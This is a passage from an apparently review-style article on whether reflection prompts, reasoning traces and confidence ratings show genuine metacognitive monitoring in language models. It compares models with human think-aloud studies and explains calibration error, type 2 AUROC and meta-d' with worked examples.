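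These are large margins, but the self-awareness rating was based partly on explicit self-monitoring, which the model had been prompted to write. So the ratings are good evidence that the prompt produced reflective wording, but weak evidence that it did anything more. The trustworthiness rating is harder to explain this way, since the volunteers were supposed to judge whether a reply's certainty matched its correctness. But a reply that sets out its plan and its checks may simply look more trustworthy.

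Elenjical and colleagues also report a threefold increase in successful self-correction. They compare 12 improvements after 24 errors (50%) with 7 improvements after 43 errors pooled from three comparison prompts. Step-by-step reasoning alone produced 3 improvements after 12 errors (25%). With so few errors, the difference between 50% and 25% could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.28).

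The experiment included a plain-answer condition and a step-by-step condition, which provided some ordinary reasoning for comparison but was not matched for length. It had no second attempt without reflection and no swapped answers. In the task of reviewing an earlier answer, even the "plain" prompt told the model to review its reasoning critically, so it did not provide a second attempt without reflection. The version with Brown's phases also told the model to prefer the previous answer unless another was clearly better. That instruction alone could reduce harm when most earlier answers are right.

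One part of the study did ask the models to regulate their own effort, by first sorting questions into those that needed the full procedure and those they could answer directly. This slightly raised Qwen's accuracy at predicting the output of programs, from 55.9% to 57.9%. But Llama's accuracy at reviewing earlier answers fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, and Elenjical and colleagues think Llama judged short questions easy because they looked easy.

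### Can models correct themselves unaided?

In 2023, reflection prompts mostly did not improve on ordinary prompts for reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of intrinsic self-correction, and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, so a request to look for problems may have pushed the model towards one of them. Different wordings of the request changed the size of the drop, but none produced a gain.

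Later models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, a kind of logic puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that a whole formula comes out true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

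The absence of harm is some evidence of checking, because a model that solved each puzzle afresh would probably have lost a few right answers. But Stav and colleagues did not test a second attempt without a reflection prompt, so they can't say how many right answers solving afresh would have lost or gained.

Where answers are harder to check, the gains shrink or disappear. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. This looks more like a habit of revising on request than monitoring.

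Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models are just as mixed. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. Zhang also compared five wordings of the revision request on the reading questions, using 11 of the models and keeping their first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the model harder to switch changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

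Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths after revision, although it also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But the older Llama 3 of the same size scored 80.7% on the same test in *Think²* without reflection. Something in the original prompt or in how the answers were extracted probably lowered the newer model's initial score, and revision may have done little more than give it room to work the problem out.

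### Reflection against another try

A few studies have included something like the second-attempt arm. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. The models were told which of their questions had failed, then tried again with either a bare request for replacements or advice they had written for themselves as keywords, an explanation or step-by-step instructions.

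The share of acceptable questions, averaged over the four kinds of retry, rose from 23% to 44%. It could not have fallen, because the study kept every question that had already passed. The bare request did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. Writing an explanation did best, by roughly one extra question, but the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models. When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from how common each kind of failure was. Most often, the models copied existing questions again, even after writing that they must not.

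*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) makes a similar comparison for small models that write programs. At 1.5 billion parameters, reflecting on a failed program scored 6.1 points lower than starting again without seeing it. At 7 billion, the two methods scored the same, but reflection used two and a half times as many tokens. Models that saw their earlier program tended to write nearly the same one again, and reflection reduced this repetition only partly. Since seeing the earlier answer can change the result of a second attempt, it is worth testing both with and without it.

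Mirzaei ran the hardest test, comparing reflection with self-consistency using the same number of tokens. None of 36 comparisons favoured the more elaborate method, and 10 favoured self-consistency. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, had exactly the same accuracy as a single step-by-step solution in five of six tests.

In one of Mirzaei's tests, a model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose the best. Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight, which held almost everything else constant. On competition maths, the 3-billion-parameter model's choice was right 52% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was two points or less and could have been chance. The smallest model picked the solution it saw first about three-quarters of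 the time, so its choices largely reflected the order of the solutions.

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of many answers, is a strong baseline. A model might detect some of its errors and still score lower, so a lower score doesn't prove that it failed to monitor. Comparing reflection with self-consistency settles which is the better use of computing power, but comparing it with a single second attempt is more informative about monitoring.

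The wording of a reflection prompt may have little effect on accuracy. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple request to check the answer with a fuller prompt that also asked the model to reflect on its reasoning and consider other interpretations. With about the same number of generations, accuracy was 69% for the simple request and 73% for the fuller prompt, a difference within the margin of error for 100 questions. Mirzaei's paired tests on 150 questions could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so most comparisons between two kinds of reflection need many more questions than researchers usually include.

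### Does reflection damage reasoning in small models?

A reflection prompt might improve a model's reasoning without changing its answer, or it might make the reasoning worse. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) had three other language models grade each step of the reasoning written by Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Asking the models to critique their reasoning lowered the average grade by 0.14 standard deviations, and asking them to verify each step lowered it by 0.15. These effects are small, though they were in the same direction in 78% of the conditions.

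Advani attributes this to "pseudo-reflection", in which the models write text that looks like reflection but introduces new mistakes. The evidence is that after self-critique, calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1% of all errors, while the shares of invented facts and faulty inferences rose. But a drop in calculation errors would raise the other shares even if the models made no additional mistakes. The lower grades are evidence that the prompts did some harm, but pseudo-reflection remains a guess about the cause. A comparison arm matched for length would help, since longer reasoning gives the graders more steps in which to find a fault.

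### Telling a model that it knows its own mind

The best evidence in favour of metacognitive prompts concerns how models express uncertainty. The *MetaFaith* study asked whether a model's wording fits its own consistency. For each assertion in a reply, another model scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then generated 20 further replies and used the share that agreed with the assertion as the model's underlying confidence. The score for a reply with *N* assertions is

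*F* = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

The scores were averaged evenly across levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Most models scored near or below that without being asked to express uncertainty. A simple request to do so helped a little. Adding a system prompt that described high metacognitive sensitivity and gave examples of hedging helped considerably more, with little effect on accuracy.

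The study also tested a prompt that kept the advice about hedging but removed the description of metacognition, which makes it one of the few to test whether the metacognitive part of a prompt matters. On trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with the hedging advice, and 0.75 when the prompt also described metacognition. Across the four models tested, the hedging advice alone produced between about half and nearly four-fifths of the gain. Liu and colleagues call the metacognitive framing crucial, but it added only a further 0.03 to 0.07, so it is better described as helpful.

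Even that remainder might come from the instruction being longer or more emphatic. An equally long description of, say, a careful writer would test for this. Still, a change of tone alone wouldn't raise the score, because a model has to hedge more where its answers vary and less where they don't. It could do this by evaluating its answer or by judging how obscure the question looks, and swapping the answers would help tell which. The score also doesn't measure whether answers are true. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as highly confident and scores well if it states that answer firmly.

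### Reactivity and prompts in human learners

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because asking them to judge their own thinking can change it, an effect called reactivity. When people study pairs of words, asking them how likely they are to remember each pair tends to improve their later memory for related pairs, but does little for unrelated ones. A common explanation is that learners look for something to base their judgment on, notice how the two words are related, and remember the pair better as a result. This fits Koriat's view that such judgments are based on cues.

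The gain in memory therefore does not measure how accurate the judgments were, since someone whose predictions are useless could still benefit from having looked for the connection. Reactivity can also hurt performance. In some studies of reasoning tests, asking for confidence ratings helped people who were already confident in their ability and hurt those who were not, perhaps because being asked reminded them of their doubts.

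The usual control is a comparison group that does the same task for the same time without making any judgments. Tests of language models need the same control because asking for a confidence rating before the answer adds text that can change the answer. The tester should therefore also measure accuracy without asking for a rating.

A classroom prompt such as "What don't you understand yet?" may not lead students to monitor their understanding. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that metacognition correlates strongly with academic performance, and that training can improve self-assessment even in children as young as three. But the correlation doesn't show that a prompt will make students use the skill. Students can skip a prompt, give a stock reply, or write a sensible plan and then ignore it. For those already checking their work, the prompt is only an interruption. Higher test scores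 may also come from extra time with the material. To know whether the prompt worked as intended, researchers therefore need a record of what students did after reading it, such as which pages they went back to and which answers they changed.

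## Reading reasoning traces and think-aloud records

In think-aloud studies, an established method in psychology, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem. A model's reasoning trace looks like a think-aloud record, and researchers have begun to sort both into the same categories. A phrase such as "that can't be right" can appear in either, but it is weaker evidence of monitoring in a trace because of how models learn to write traces.

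### Coding what people say

People who explain their thinking afterwards tend to reconstruct it, so researchers prefer to record them thinking aloud as they work. Coders then cut the transcript into short segments and assign each a category from a written manual. In an algebra problem, "multiply both sides by three" is a cognitive step, because it works on the equation. "This is taking too long, I'll try another way" is metacognitive, because the speaker judges her progress and changes her method as a result. Many segments are harder to classify. For example, "So that's twelve, right?" could be a check or just a way of talking, so the manual needs a rule for such cases.

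The amount of metacognition counted in a transcript depends on the coding rules. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, sort reasoning into 28 elements and call five of them metacognitive controls. One of these, evaluation, includes judging whether the reasoning as a whole is on track. They classify checking a single step as verification, which they list with ordinary reasoning operations. In Nelson and Narens's framework, checking one's own step can also be monitoring, so anyone measuring metacognition has to look at both categories.

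Two coders should work independently on at least part of the material, to show how far the results depend on who does the coding. Raw agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 200 segments and each marks 20 as metacognitive, but they have only 10 of those in common. They agree on 180 of the 200 segments, or 90%, mostly because both leave the ordinary segments unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

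κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement the coders would reach if each marked segments at random at their usual rate. Here it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. κ ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, so these coders need a better manual.

Even a well-coded transcript leaves a lot out. People don't mention steps they have practised many times, and monitoring can also become automatic. A skilled solver may slow down or glance back at a line without saying anything. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, add that limits on working memory lead to pauses and unfinished sentences when a problem gets difficult, which is when monitoring would be most worth recording. If someone makes no metacognitive remarks, that is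 therefore poor evidence that they weren't monitoring. An independent record can fill some of the gaps. The students in that paper's data, for example, used tutoring software that also logged their hints and attempts.

### One trace, line by line

Here is an invented trace for the problem "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?"

| Line | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
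| 1 | I need the price before the discount. | Sets a goal |
| 2 | 20% of 80 is 16, so it was 80 + 16 = 96. | Cognitive step, wrong |
| 3 | Wait, let me check that. | Announces a check |
| 4 | 20% off 96 leaves 76.80, but the jacket costs 80. | Check that finds a conflict |
| 5 | I took the 20% from the wrong price. | Diagnoses the error |
| 6 | 80 is 80% of the original, so it was 80 / 0.8 = 100. | New method |
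| 7 | Let me double-check: 20% off 100 is 80. Yes. | Check that confirms the answer |

Lines 4 to 6 are better evidence of monitoring than lines 3 and 7, because in them the model finds a conflict, explains it and changes its method. Someone counting reflective phrases would pick out lines 3 and 7 instead, but line 3 does no checking. The model could have followed it with "80 plus 16 is 96, so that's right", which repeats the sum and misses the mistake.

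If a student had said those lines, most psychologists would call them monitoring followed by regulation. In a trace, they justify a similar description of what the model did. They don't show that the model had privileged access, since anyone who could read line 2 could have made the same check. They also don't show that line 4 led to line 6, because the model might have found the right method on a second pass anyway.

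Researchers with thousands of traces usually automate the coding. The crudest method is to count marker words. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) estimates how often models correct themselves from words such as "wait" and "actually", with a different list for each model. Kimi-K3's list includes "hmm", while GPT-5.4's includes "rechecking". Comparing the counts across models is risky because the lists differ and because three of the models, including GPT-5.4, provide only a summary of their reasoning, which can leave out a "wait" or introduce one.

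Other researchers use a second model to judge what each passage does. The prompts in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instruct the model to decide first whether a step is reflective, then whether the reflection merely affirms what came before. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow a clear sign of error, like the one in line 4, from corrections that start with a suspicion. But it examines only traces that end with the right answer, so it does not count failed corrections.

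Coding for function improves accuracy. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested two coding methods on 110 traces in which people had confirmed 62 effective revisions. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of real revisions that a method finds with the share of its finds that are real. The score was 65% for reflective phrases alone and 80% for criteria that also tracked the current answer, the evidence for it and how well the two fit.

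### Why the wording counts for less in a model

Students and models both learn to say "wait" from other people's words. Psychologists have decades of other evidence that people monitor their thinking, so when a student says "wait", monitoring probably prompted it. The question is whether monitoring also prompts a model to say it. A model's training text is full of people saying "wait" and "let me check", and later training that rewards right answers can also reinforce whatever wording came before them.

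*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reflective training text can help a model without teaching it to catch mistakes. The researchers trained two small models on maths traces cut off at either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the longer, more reflective traces scored about 4 percentage points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and corrections after the first answer for only 0.3.

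Models can also write metacognitive remarks for characters. In *MetaCLASS* (2026), each simulated student has a short inner monologue. The rate of metacognitive markers was 15.6% for students with an accurate view of their ability and 8.1% for overconfident ones. *MetaCLASS* interprets this difference as overconfident students reflecting less. We would also expect it from a model that can imitate how overconfident people talk, whether or not the model monitors anything.

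When people think aloud, their remarks mostly report thinking that happens outside the speech itself. A "wait" in a reasoning trace becomes part of the input for the text that follows, so it can change that text without reporting anything about the model's state.

### People and models on the same problems

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far. They recruited 240 people online to think aloud over 30 problems that needed no expertise. Ten were maths or science problems told as stories, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. The participants produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen open-weight models then solved each problem once, giving 450 traces. GPT-4.1 scored every record on each of the 28 elements as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). The researchers adjusted the scores for length because longer records contain more of almost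 everything.

Even after this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' traces, perhaps partly because people leave some of their thinking unsaid. Self-awareness and awareness of context, both metacognitive controls in this scheme, appeared more often in people's speech.

People's failures were also easier to spot. Their average score for logical coherence was 1.81 when they answered correctly and 1.02 when they did not, whereas the models' score fell by only 0.17. Metacognitive controls made up 25% of the coded elements when people were wrong, compared with 17% when they were right. Some of them said they weren't good at this type of problem. The models' share of metacognitive controls did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. But their traces contained much less checking of individual steps when the answer was wrong, with an average score of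 0.21, compared with 0.79 when it was right.

The kind of problem mattered too. This table shows how the scores changed between the story problems and the open-ended cases.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification of steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models check their work where they can recompute an answer, because their training rewarded answers that a program could verify. The size of the last two drops makes this plausible.

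The results on self-awareness are less secure. Two people coded a pilot set to help develop the instructions, but Li and colleagues report no measure of agreement for the main set. The category is also broad. It included a participant's remark, on a problem about a friend who is slow to answer texts, that her hurt feelings might not be logical, but a model has no friend to feel hurt by. The comparison of right and wrong answers also pools all three kinds of problem. If people failed more often on the open-ended cases, where they talk about themselves more anyway, that alone would raise the share of self-awareness in their wrong answers.

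Borchers and colleagues tested whether a model can produce a realistic think-aloud record. They took 630 remarks from ten students working on chemistry problems and told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and write the student's next remark. They measured how close each remark was in meaning to the one before it, on a scale where 1 is the closest. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' real ones, and 0.44 higher when the prompt also included the problem and the tutor's feedback. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a complete solution.

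GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. On average, it gave them a 69% chance of getting the next step right, or 83% with the fuller prompt, but they got about 36% of the steps right. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps they would get right.

This was role-play, so it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4.1 can judge its own work. The prompts were also deliberately short and didn't describe how novices think. Still, the model wrote like a textbook even when told to think like a beginner, which is a reason not to treat a smooth, confident trace as a sign that the process behind it went smoothly.

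### How often reflection changes the answer

The simplest test that goes beyond wording is to check whether reflection changes the answer. Kang and colleagues did this for eight models on five sets of maths problems, using about 27,000 traces. They found each point where a trace reached an answer and treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

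These figures probably understate how useful reflection is. Someone who rechecks a correct sum and leaves it unchanged has still checked it. The method also misses any mistake that a model catches before it reaches its first answer.

The share of wrong answers that models correct is more informative. Guo and colleagues report this for eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that stand for a word or phrase. Depending on the model, models corrected 3% to 23% of their wrong first answers and changed 0% to 11% of their right first answers to wrong ones. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest correction rate. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 58%.

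Guo and colleagues also looked at traces in which the model explicitly noted a conflict, such as one between its answer and a clue. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of these traces contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also sometimes found a better interpretation and then dropped it. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found. This looks like monitoring without control, but the annotators knew the solution and the model did not, so the model may have had no good way to tell that the interpretation it dropped was better. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also based on very little text, since their visible reasoning averaged only 100 to 150 characters per puzzle.

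### Does reflection follow errors?

If "wait" signals that a model has detected an error, it should be more common after mistakes than after correct steps. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) comes close to testing this with more than a million traces, mostly from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model working on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o marked the traces in which the reasoning changed direction partway through, and it agreed well with the majority of human coders (κ = 0.79).

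Such shifts occurred in about 6% of all traces. For the small Qwen model, traces with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one. Much of this gap comes from the block puzzles, which the model almost never solved and where shifts were most frequent. On maths alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, and the difference fell to about 8 percentage points after adjusting for shifts being more common on some problems than others.

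d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are a symptom of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. The lower accuracy doesn't settle this, because error detection would produce it too. People who have just seen a doctor are less healthy than average, and the visit isn't usually the reason. Better evidence for their view is that shifts didn't consistently follow the model's uncertainty, which they measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Greater uncertainty went with more shifts in crosswords but fewer in maths. This counts against error detection in small models, and may not carry over to the much larger ones in use today.

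Findings on problem difficulty also seem to conflict. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier maths problems than on harder ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection responded to the risk of error. Guo and colleagues counted turning points in the reasoning and found 0.03 per problem on the fairly easy MATH-500 set and 0.32 on the harder AIME 2024. Both results make sense if models routinely confirm their answers to easy problems and change course mainly when they are struggling. The two teams used different models and definitions, so this explanation is only a guess.

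### Removing a reflection or planting an error

Editing a trace is the most direct way to find out whether a reflective sentence affects the answer. Kang and colleagues stopped models from reflecting further once the models had produced plausible answers. This reduced reasoning tokens by 24.5%, and accuracy fell by less than 3%, which suggests that most of the reflection was unnecessary but some of it was useful.

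Guo and colleagues removed the reasoning that came before a reflection, using 60 puzzles on which Qwen 3.7 Plus had a wrong answer and had just noted a conflict. The model kept the wrong answer 57% of the time when it continued from its own earlier reasoning, but only 25% of the time when it was given just the puzzle and a standard description of the evidence and the conflict. The earlier reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to keep its answer even after it had noted the conflict. Removing that reasoning raised the share of right answers less, from 10% to 18%, and led to more errors on puzzles where the model's answer had been right.

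Adding a reflective sentence can also help. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran their maths problems a second time with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. Their counts imply that the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose because more of its first answers were wrong than right. As with the reflection prompts in the previous section, a second attempt without the cue might have raised accuracy as much.

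Planting an error would test detection more directly. In the jacket trace, a tester could change the end of line 6 to "80 / 0.8 = 110" and let the model continue. In other traces, the tester would reword the line but keep it correct, because any edit might look out of place. If "let me double-check" is equally common after both kinds of edit, the phrase is probably a habit. If it is more common after errors and the model then recovers, the model is detecting errors and acting on them. A model might also recover without any reflective phrase, which a count of phrases would miss.

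Li and colleagues suggest changing the outcome of a check to see whether the final answer also changes. The tester could rewrite line 4 so that $96 appears to pass. If the model then answers $96, the written check was guiding it. If it still answers $100, something other than the written check produced the correction.

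## Scoring confidence separately from ability

Confidence ratings are easier to score than reflective text, because a tester can compare each one with an answer that was right or wrong. But a single rating is little evidence of how well a model monitors itself. A model that writes "85%" and is wrong may have judged its chances perfectly, since 15% of the answers with that rating should be wrong. The tester needs many ratings, and a scoring method that doesn't credit a model with good monitoring just because it knows a lot.

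Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 trivia questions in their own words and mark each answer as high or low confidence.

| | Person: right | Person: wrong | Model: right | Model: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 10 | 88 | 9 |
| Low confidence | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The model is more accurate, with 90 right answers to the person's 70. But an editor with time to recheck only the low-confidence answers would find 20 of the person's 30 errors by checking 40 answers, and only one of the model's ten errors by checking three.

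### Calibration error

To compare confidence with accuracy, we have to assign each rating a number. If "high" means 95% and "low" means 55%, the person's average confidence is 79%, which is 9 points above their accuracy of 70%. The model's average confidence is 93.8%, only 3.8 points above its accuracy. The amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy is called overconfidence, and it is the simplest measure of metacognitive bias.

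An average can hide errors that cancel out, so most studies of language models report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. The person's high-confidence answers are right 83% of the time and the low-confidence ones 50% of the time, so the gaps are 11.7 and 5 points and the ECE is 9 points. The model's high-confidence answers are right 91% of the time. Its three low-confidence answers are right more often than their rating implies, but they carry little weight, and its ECE is 4.5 points.

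The model is better calibrated on both measures, mainly because it gives almost every answer a high confidence rating and almost every answer is right. If the questions were harder and its accuracy fell to 60% while its ratings stayed the same, it would be overconfident by 34 points. Calibration therefore depends on both how the model rates its confidence and how hard the questions are.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. It was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The answers and ratings were identical in all three calculations, so ECEs from studies with different bins are hard to compare.

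Calibration matters to anyone who takes "95%" literally, and it is the easier of the two problems to fix. If we relabel the person's "high" as 83% and "low" as 50%, the calibration error on these answers drops to zero. But relabelling doesn't change which answers got which rating, so it would not help the editor find the model's other nine errors.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The editor needs a measure of metacognitive sensitivity. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) derives such measures from a table of four counts like the one above. The type 2 hit rate, *H*, is the share of right answers given with high confidence. The type 2 false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. For the person, *H* is 71% and *F* is 33%. For the model, *H* is 98% and *F* is 90%.

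On a scale with more than two ratings, the tester can draw the line between "high" and "low" in several places. Plotting *H* against *F* for each line gives a curve, and the area under it is the type 2 AUROC. This is the score used earlier for the Gemma models, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. With a single line,

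AUROC = (1 + *H* − *F*) / 2,

which comes to about 0.69 for the person and 0.54 for the model, where 0.5 is chance. So the model is better calibrated and monitors worse.

These ratings are hardly evidence that the model monitors at all, because three answers picked at random from its 100 would include at least one error 27% of the time. But its low score has two possible causes. The model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may be able to but still rate nearly everything "high". Because it gave only three low ratings, it could not have scored above 0.65 even if all three had gone to errors, whereas the person could have reached 0.93. A finer rating scale would help to show which cause is right, because the 97 high ratings might then spread out.

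Psychologists long used simple correlations between confidence and correctness. Fleming and Lau advise against this because a person's general level of confidence distorts the correlation. Someone too modest to rate any answer high will show little correlation, no matter how well she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. An AUROC built from several confidence cutoffs in theory avoids this problem, provided the person or model uses a range of ratings.

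### How ability gets into the score

AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it depends partly on ability. Someone who guesses at every question in a two-option task will get about half of them right by luck and can't tell which half, so her AUROC will be about 0.5 however good her self-knowledge is. As she gets better at the task, she has more to base her confidence on, so her AUROC can rise even if her self-knowledge hasn't improved.

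Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, makes this precise. Suppose the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Ability is measured by

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is how often someone answers "positive" for positive reviews, and the false-alarm rate is how often they do so for negative ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With rates of 84% and 16%, *d*′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, *d*′ does not fall just because someone prefers to say "positive".

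An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers. For three such observers, if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and they have no preference for either option, the theory gives these values.

| *d*′ | Answers right | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three monitor as well as their evidence allows, but their AUROCs differ widely. An AUROC of 0.75 might be close to ideal on a hard task and well below ideal on an easy one.

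Meta-*d*′ deals with this by working backwards from the ratings to the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. Dividing meta-*d*′ by the actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio, the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. If *d*′ is 2 and meta-*d*′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the answer and the rating. The M-ratio can also exceed 1, which Liu and colleagues explain as confidence that draws on information beyond what produced the answer, such as evidence that arrives after the choice.

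The M-ratio removes much of the influence of ability, though probably not all. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found that all four measures it examined, including the M-ratio, correlated significantly with *d*′. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people doing two-choice tasks. None had every desirable property, and many depended strongly on task performance. Most of the measures also gave rather different results when the same people came back for another session.

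Small samples are another problem. Rahnev deliberately worsened the confidence ratings on 2% of the answers, lowering them by a point where the answer was right and raising them by a point where it was wrong. This lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations of their normal fluctuation with 50 answers, and 1.04 with 400. So even 400 answers would barely reveal a change of this size, and many studies of language models use fewer.

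### Three models on two-choice tasks

Sample size is less of a concern in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks with two options each. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, giving an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Servajean and Servajean estimated meta-*d*′ with a statistical method from *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), which also shows how uncertain each estimate is.

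| Task | Model | *d*′ | Meta-*d*′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
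| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, so the confidence ratings reflected only part of the evidence behind the answers. The share lost ranged from about a tenth to about a third.

The choice of measure matters most when we compare the same model across tasks. DeepSeek's M-ratio hardly changed from the first task to the last, while its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57. Its *d*′ fell too, so the drop in AUROC alone doesn't show that its monitoring got worse. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and *d*′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and M-ratio can even rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio.

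Mistral's result on the last task shows that scale use also affects the AUROC. An ideal observer with a meta-*d*′ of 0.86 and a continuous scale would have an AUROC of about 0.64, whereas Mistral's was 0.55. Outside the first task, the models left much of the five-point scale unused, and Mistral mainly used two ratings. Meta-*d*′ can correct for this, but only by assuming equal bell curves, and Mistral's M-ratio on the last task could plausibly be anywhere between 0.58 and 0.81.

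These are among the best measurements we have of whether a model's ratings track correctness. They don't show how the models arrive at the ratings, and Servajean and Servajean explicitly make no claim about genuine self-monitoring. The ideal observer behind the M-ratio is a first-order system, since it takes its confidence from the same signal that produced its answer. A model could therefore reach a perfect M-ratio of 1 without separately evaluating its decisions. The study also found that the models usually became more cautious about an answer when the prompt described it as risky, which is a different kind of evidence because it concerns what they choose to do.

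### Open-ended questions need another measure

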